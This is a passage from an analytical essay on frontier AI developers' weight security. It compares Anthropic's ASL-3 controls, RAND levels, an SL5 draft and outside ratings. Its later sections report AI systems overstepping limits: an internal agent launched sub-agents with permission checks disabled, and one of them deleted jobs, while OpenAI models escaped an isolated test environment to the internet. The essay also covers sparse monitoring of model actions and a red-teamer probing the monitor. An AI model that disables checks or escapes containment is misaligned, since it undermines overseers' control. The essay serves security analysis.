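Public lists of security measures probably also understate detection. Developers have good reason to disclose their barriers but not their alarms, because an alarm loses much of its value once attackers know what triggers it, while a login key works just as well when they know about it.

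### Anthropic's ten controls

Anthropic provides the most material to sort. It protects the weights of its more capable models with safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) described ten notable ASL-3 controls. Anthropic didn't assign them to NIST functions, so the sorting in the table is a judgement. The last column, which lists what an attacker might already have when each control takes effect, is also a judgement.

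| Control | Main function | What the attacker might already have |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outbound bandwidth | Protect | Access to the weights |
| A second employee's approval for access to weights | Protect | One employee's account |
| Only approved software runs on staff devices | Protect | Malware on a laptop |
| Hardware login keys | Protect | Nothing |
| Only approved devices can log in to systems with weights | Protect | Nothing |
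| Weights can't go to cloud storage outside the company's perimeter | Protect | An account that can copy weights |
| Privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour | Protect | Stolen credentials |
| Network segmentation | Protect | A less sensitive system |
| Central logging with automatic alerts | Detect | A foothold somewhere |
| Sensitive operations work only from approved network locations | Protect | Stolen credentials |

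Nine of the ten fit "protect" and one fits "detect", so by function alone Anthropic looks like a prevention-first company.

However, the last column shows that a supporter of assume breach could endorse most of the list. Only the login keys and the device check work purely at the point of entry. The other eight controls help against someone who already has a foothold, or seven do if malware that can't run doesn't count as a foothold. Anthropic often explains these controls by supposing a partial breach. For example, it wants hourly logins in case someone steals credentials, and segmentation in case an attacker takes over a less sensitive system.

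Anthropic says its programme includes controls for containing and repairing incidents, but none of its ten examples is one. The list also has no control specifically for physical attacks or attacks through suppliers, although Anthropic counts both among the six main kinds of attack it plans for. The contractors who used Mythos Preview without permission in April got their key through a flaw in a data-collection platform, and none of the ten controls clearly covers such a flaw.

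### Longer lists from the same company

Anthropic's security looks more balanced in two earlier documents. Anthropic's (2026) policy history lists 17 measures that the company planned in October 2024, many of them already in place. Its 2025 report on its ASL-3 implementation groups security measures under six headings. The next table counts each item once, under its main function.

| List | Govern | Identify | Protect | Detect | Respond | Recover |
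|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 planned measures, October 2024 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Six headings, 2025 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten notable controls, February 2026 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The four detection measures from 2024 were central analysis of logs, monitoring of access to the weights, honeypots that include fake weights, and sweeps of Anthropic's premises for surveillance devices. Another four, including a software inventory and simulated attacks by outside specialists, would help the company find its weaknesses. The plan for log analysis also covered some response, since it included playbooks for investigating alerts.

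Protection accounts for about half the items in Anthropic's 2024 list and nine-tenths in its 2026 list, but this is weak evidence that the company changed its priorities. The 2024 list was a broad plan and the 2026 list was a selection of highlights, so Anthropic may still have all four kinds of detection. Similarly, three of the 2025 headings are about governance (resourcing, existing guidance and audits) and none of the 2026 items are, though Anthropic presumably still audits its security.

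The choice of highlights does less to explain the zeros in the last column, because they appear in all three lists. Anthropic may have a private plan for stolen weights, but since it was willing to tell attackers about its fake weights, it could also have said that it had a plan without giving details.

### Redacted caveats and excluded attackers

Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists weight security under "blocking interventions", alongside sandboxes and code reviews, and covers most monitoring separately. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) goes through the appendix on weight security, which lists the same ten controls. Anthropic attached caveats to six of them but redacted these from the public version, without indicating which six.

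A caveat might mean that a control doesn't yet cover every system, or that staff can bypass it in an emergency. Either could matter more than whether the control belongs under "protect" or "detect". In February, Anthropic had marked a redaction on only one of the ten, the second employee's approval. Anthropic also changed its approach to redaction between the two reports, so the increase in redactions doesn't necessarily mean that security got worse.

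Anthropic is more open about the attackers it doesn't expect to stop. Its ASL-3 standard is meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, roughly ten non-state groups with comparable resources, and "sophisticated insiders". In August, Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, including itself, could yet stop sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day attacks.

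In the February report, Anthropic defined "sophisticated" insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. A disgruntled researcher with the right permissions would qualify without any special skill. The second employee's approval should still make theft harder for such a person, but Anthropic doesn't promise that its defences would be enough.

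Anthropic introduced this exclusion in May 2025, the month it released Claude Opus 4 and announced its first ASL-3 protections. Until then, according to the company's policy history, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Because of the wider exclusion, a developer could meet ASL-3 in full and still fall short of RAND's similarly named SL3, which is meant to stop a class of attackers (OC3) that includes an insider.

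Anthropic expects the problem to get harder. It keeps adding computing power from providers whose security varies, and its models' abilities are improving faster than its defences. Stealing the weights also becomes more attractive as Anthropic closes the easier ways of getting unrestricted use of a model, for example by checking customers' identities and making distillation harder. Similarly, when British banks introduced chip and PIN, fraud moved elsewhere. If Anthropic is right, a developer that gets better at preventing misuse of its public service should also spend more on weight security.

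### How much the monitoring covers

A single entry for monitoring can cover very different amounts of activity. Anthropic also uses language models to review what its own models do inside the company. This is mainly a check on the models' behaviour rather than a defence against outside thieves, but Anthropic gives coverage figures for it.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company reviewed all the extended reasoning from its most common agent software and a quarter of the consequential actions by common coding agents. It reviewed 0.2 percent of other internal traffic in which a model used tools. If each request has an independent 0.2 percent chance of review, 100 such requests have an 82 percent chance of all going unreviewed. The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models all happened in this lightly monitored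 traffic.

The report describes one incident that Anthropic's monitoring missed completely. An employee whose AI use Anthropic didn't log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Staff noticed because the jobs were gone, but if the agent had copied a file instead, nothing would have been missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

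Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping their permission checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters. Adding the controls first is consistent with prioritising prevention when staff are busy, but blocking one dangerous setting may simply have been quicker than extending monitoring to everyone.

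Other evidence from the same system suggests that detection has grown. In February, an AI control researcher was reading about 20 transcripts a week selected by the software, along with summaries of others. By August, the software was selecting about 50 a week for people to read. A staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Human review more than doubled while the published list of barriers stayed the same, which is the opposite of what we would expect from crowding out. But the amount of work agents do may have grown even faster.

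### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other developers have also committed to protecting model weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found such commitments in 11 of the company policies it compared. Only nine set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer promises further precautions. But commitments to protect weights often state a goal and name few controls, so there is little to classify as either preventing a breach or assuming one.

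Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework mostly recommends levels from RAND's scale for models with particular dangerous abilities. Each RAND level includes measures from several functions, so the recommendation doesn't show which function Google puts first. xAI's 2025 framework aims to stop motivated attackers without state backing, much like ASL-3. Meta's 2025 framework limits access to its riskiest models to a small group and calls for protections against hacking and exfiltration. Both measures fit "protect", but two are too few to say much about Meta's priorities.

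The most specific control attributed to OpenAI is a "deny-by-default" policy for outbound connections, which the press reported in 2025. The policy stops a system from connecting to the internet unless someone has approved the connection. Because it restricts where data can go, it complements a bandwidth cap, which limits how much data can leave.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows that a published policy can differ greatly from what happens on a network. Its models reached the internet from a test environment that was supposed to isolate them, so either the policy didn't apply there or the models got around it. Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's detection and response comes from its disclosures after that incident, including that staff didn't act on an alert in June. Throughout those weeks, OpenAI could truthfully have listed monitoring and on-call staff among its controls.

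### What RAND and the SL5 draft ask for

Developers may emphasise barriers partly because the standards written for them do. RAND singled out eight priorities for AI companies in its 2024 report. Five are protective: keep copies of the weights on a small number of controlled systems, give fewer people access, harden the interfaces to the model, build several layers of defence, and adopt confidential computing. The other three are a security plan ("govern"), a programme for spotting insider threats ("detect"), and attacks by outside red teams ("identify"). None of the eight is mainly about response or recovery.

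RAND's full benchmarks include some incident response, but they don't cover planning for a successful theft. A company that followed only the benchmarks could reach a high security level without deciding what to do if its weights were stolen.

The SL5 draft goes further in the same direction. Its ten families of controls mostly require protective measures, such as isolated networks, sealed rooms, AI chips that treat their host as untrusted, and staff screening. The draft has no family for incident response or for contingency planning, which covers keeping operations going or restoring them after a disruption, although NIST's general catalogue of security controls has a separate family for each.

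According to the draft, it covers measures with long lead times first and relies on existing standards for the rest. On a charitable reading, the draft is one part of a larger programme and the omission reflects a sensible order of work. Counting its families would then be as misleading as counting Anthropic's ten highlights.

On a more critical reading, existing standards cover how to remove an intruder and restore a damaged system, but not how to respond when a rival state has a working copy of the model. Some preparation for that also takes a long time. The task force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months, but the BRICKSTORM intrusions lasted an average of 393 days. A developer that began keeping long-term logs only when the switch started would, by the end of those six months, have less than half the records it needed to investigate an average intrusion of that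 kind. Staff clearances and agreements with governments can also take longer than six months.

Even if the charitable reading explains the first version, the critical one is a reason to change a later version. Until then, the draft could unintentionally crowd out some response measures. Managers tend to fund what a standard lists, and one who has paid for every item in the draft may assume that the company is prepared for an attack by a top-tier state. The task force could reduce this risk with little effort by adding a short list of the response measures that need an early start.

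### The December 2026 ratings

The reviews behind the Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 are the closest thing to an outside judgement of developers' actual security. They put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. EconoTimes' summary of the report, *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), gives the same rating, while Mehta's, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), puts both companies below SL3. The difference matters for ordinary criminals, whom a company below SL3 may not reliably stop. It matters much less for a state such as China, since even SL3 isn't enough to stop one.

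In *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, Faisal (2026) reports criticism of both companies by two former US officials. Brianna Rosen, who worked at the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' security practices, told the Financial Times that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that experts had been warning about this for years. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between how the companies talk about risk and what they spend on cybersecurity. She thought they could do much more and that governments should require it.

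Anthropic's reply that RAND had no access to its systems is a reasonable objection to a precise rating. Outside reviewers may rate a company too low because they can't see its secret controls, or too high because they can't tell that a documented control covers only some systems. Anthropic's six redacted caveats make an overly high rating a real possibility.

The reply does less to answer the broader criticism, because Anthropic itself says in its August report that its defences aren't good enough against states. According to Faisal, the company says it is investing heavily to close the gap. Reuters could not verify the Financial Times report, and the rating comes from unnamed sources, but it is close to Thiergart's informal 2025 estimate.

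A rating at or below SL3 doesn't fit well with the idea that prevention has crowded out detection at these companies. Much of what RAND requires at SL3 is preventive, so a company that falls short of it has probably underinvested in prevention too. Neuberger's criticism also concerns companies' total spending, not how they divide it.

However, the rating doesn't show whether one kind of control is crowding out another. RAND's levels combine every kind of control, and a serious gap in one area can keep a company from reaching a level. One developer might miss SL3 because too many employees can copy the weights, and another because nobody reads its alerts at night. Both would get the same rating, although the first should put new money into barriers and the second into detection.

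Reviewers with access to a company's systems could rate its prevention, detection and response separately each year, and publish the ratings without revealing how to evade any alarm. If a company's prevention rating rose while its detection rating fell, that would be the first public evidence of prevention crowding out detection at an AI developer.
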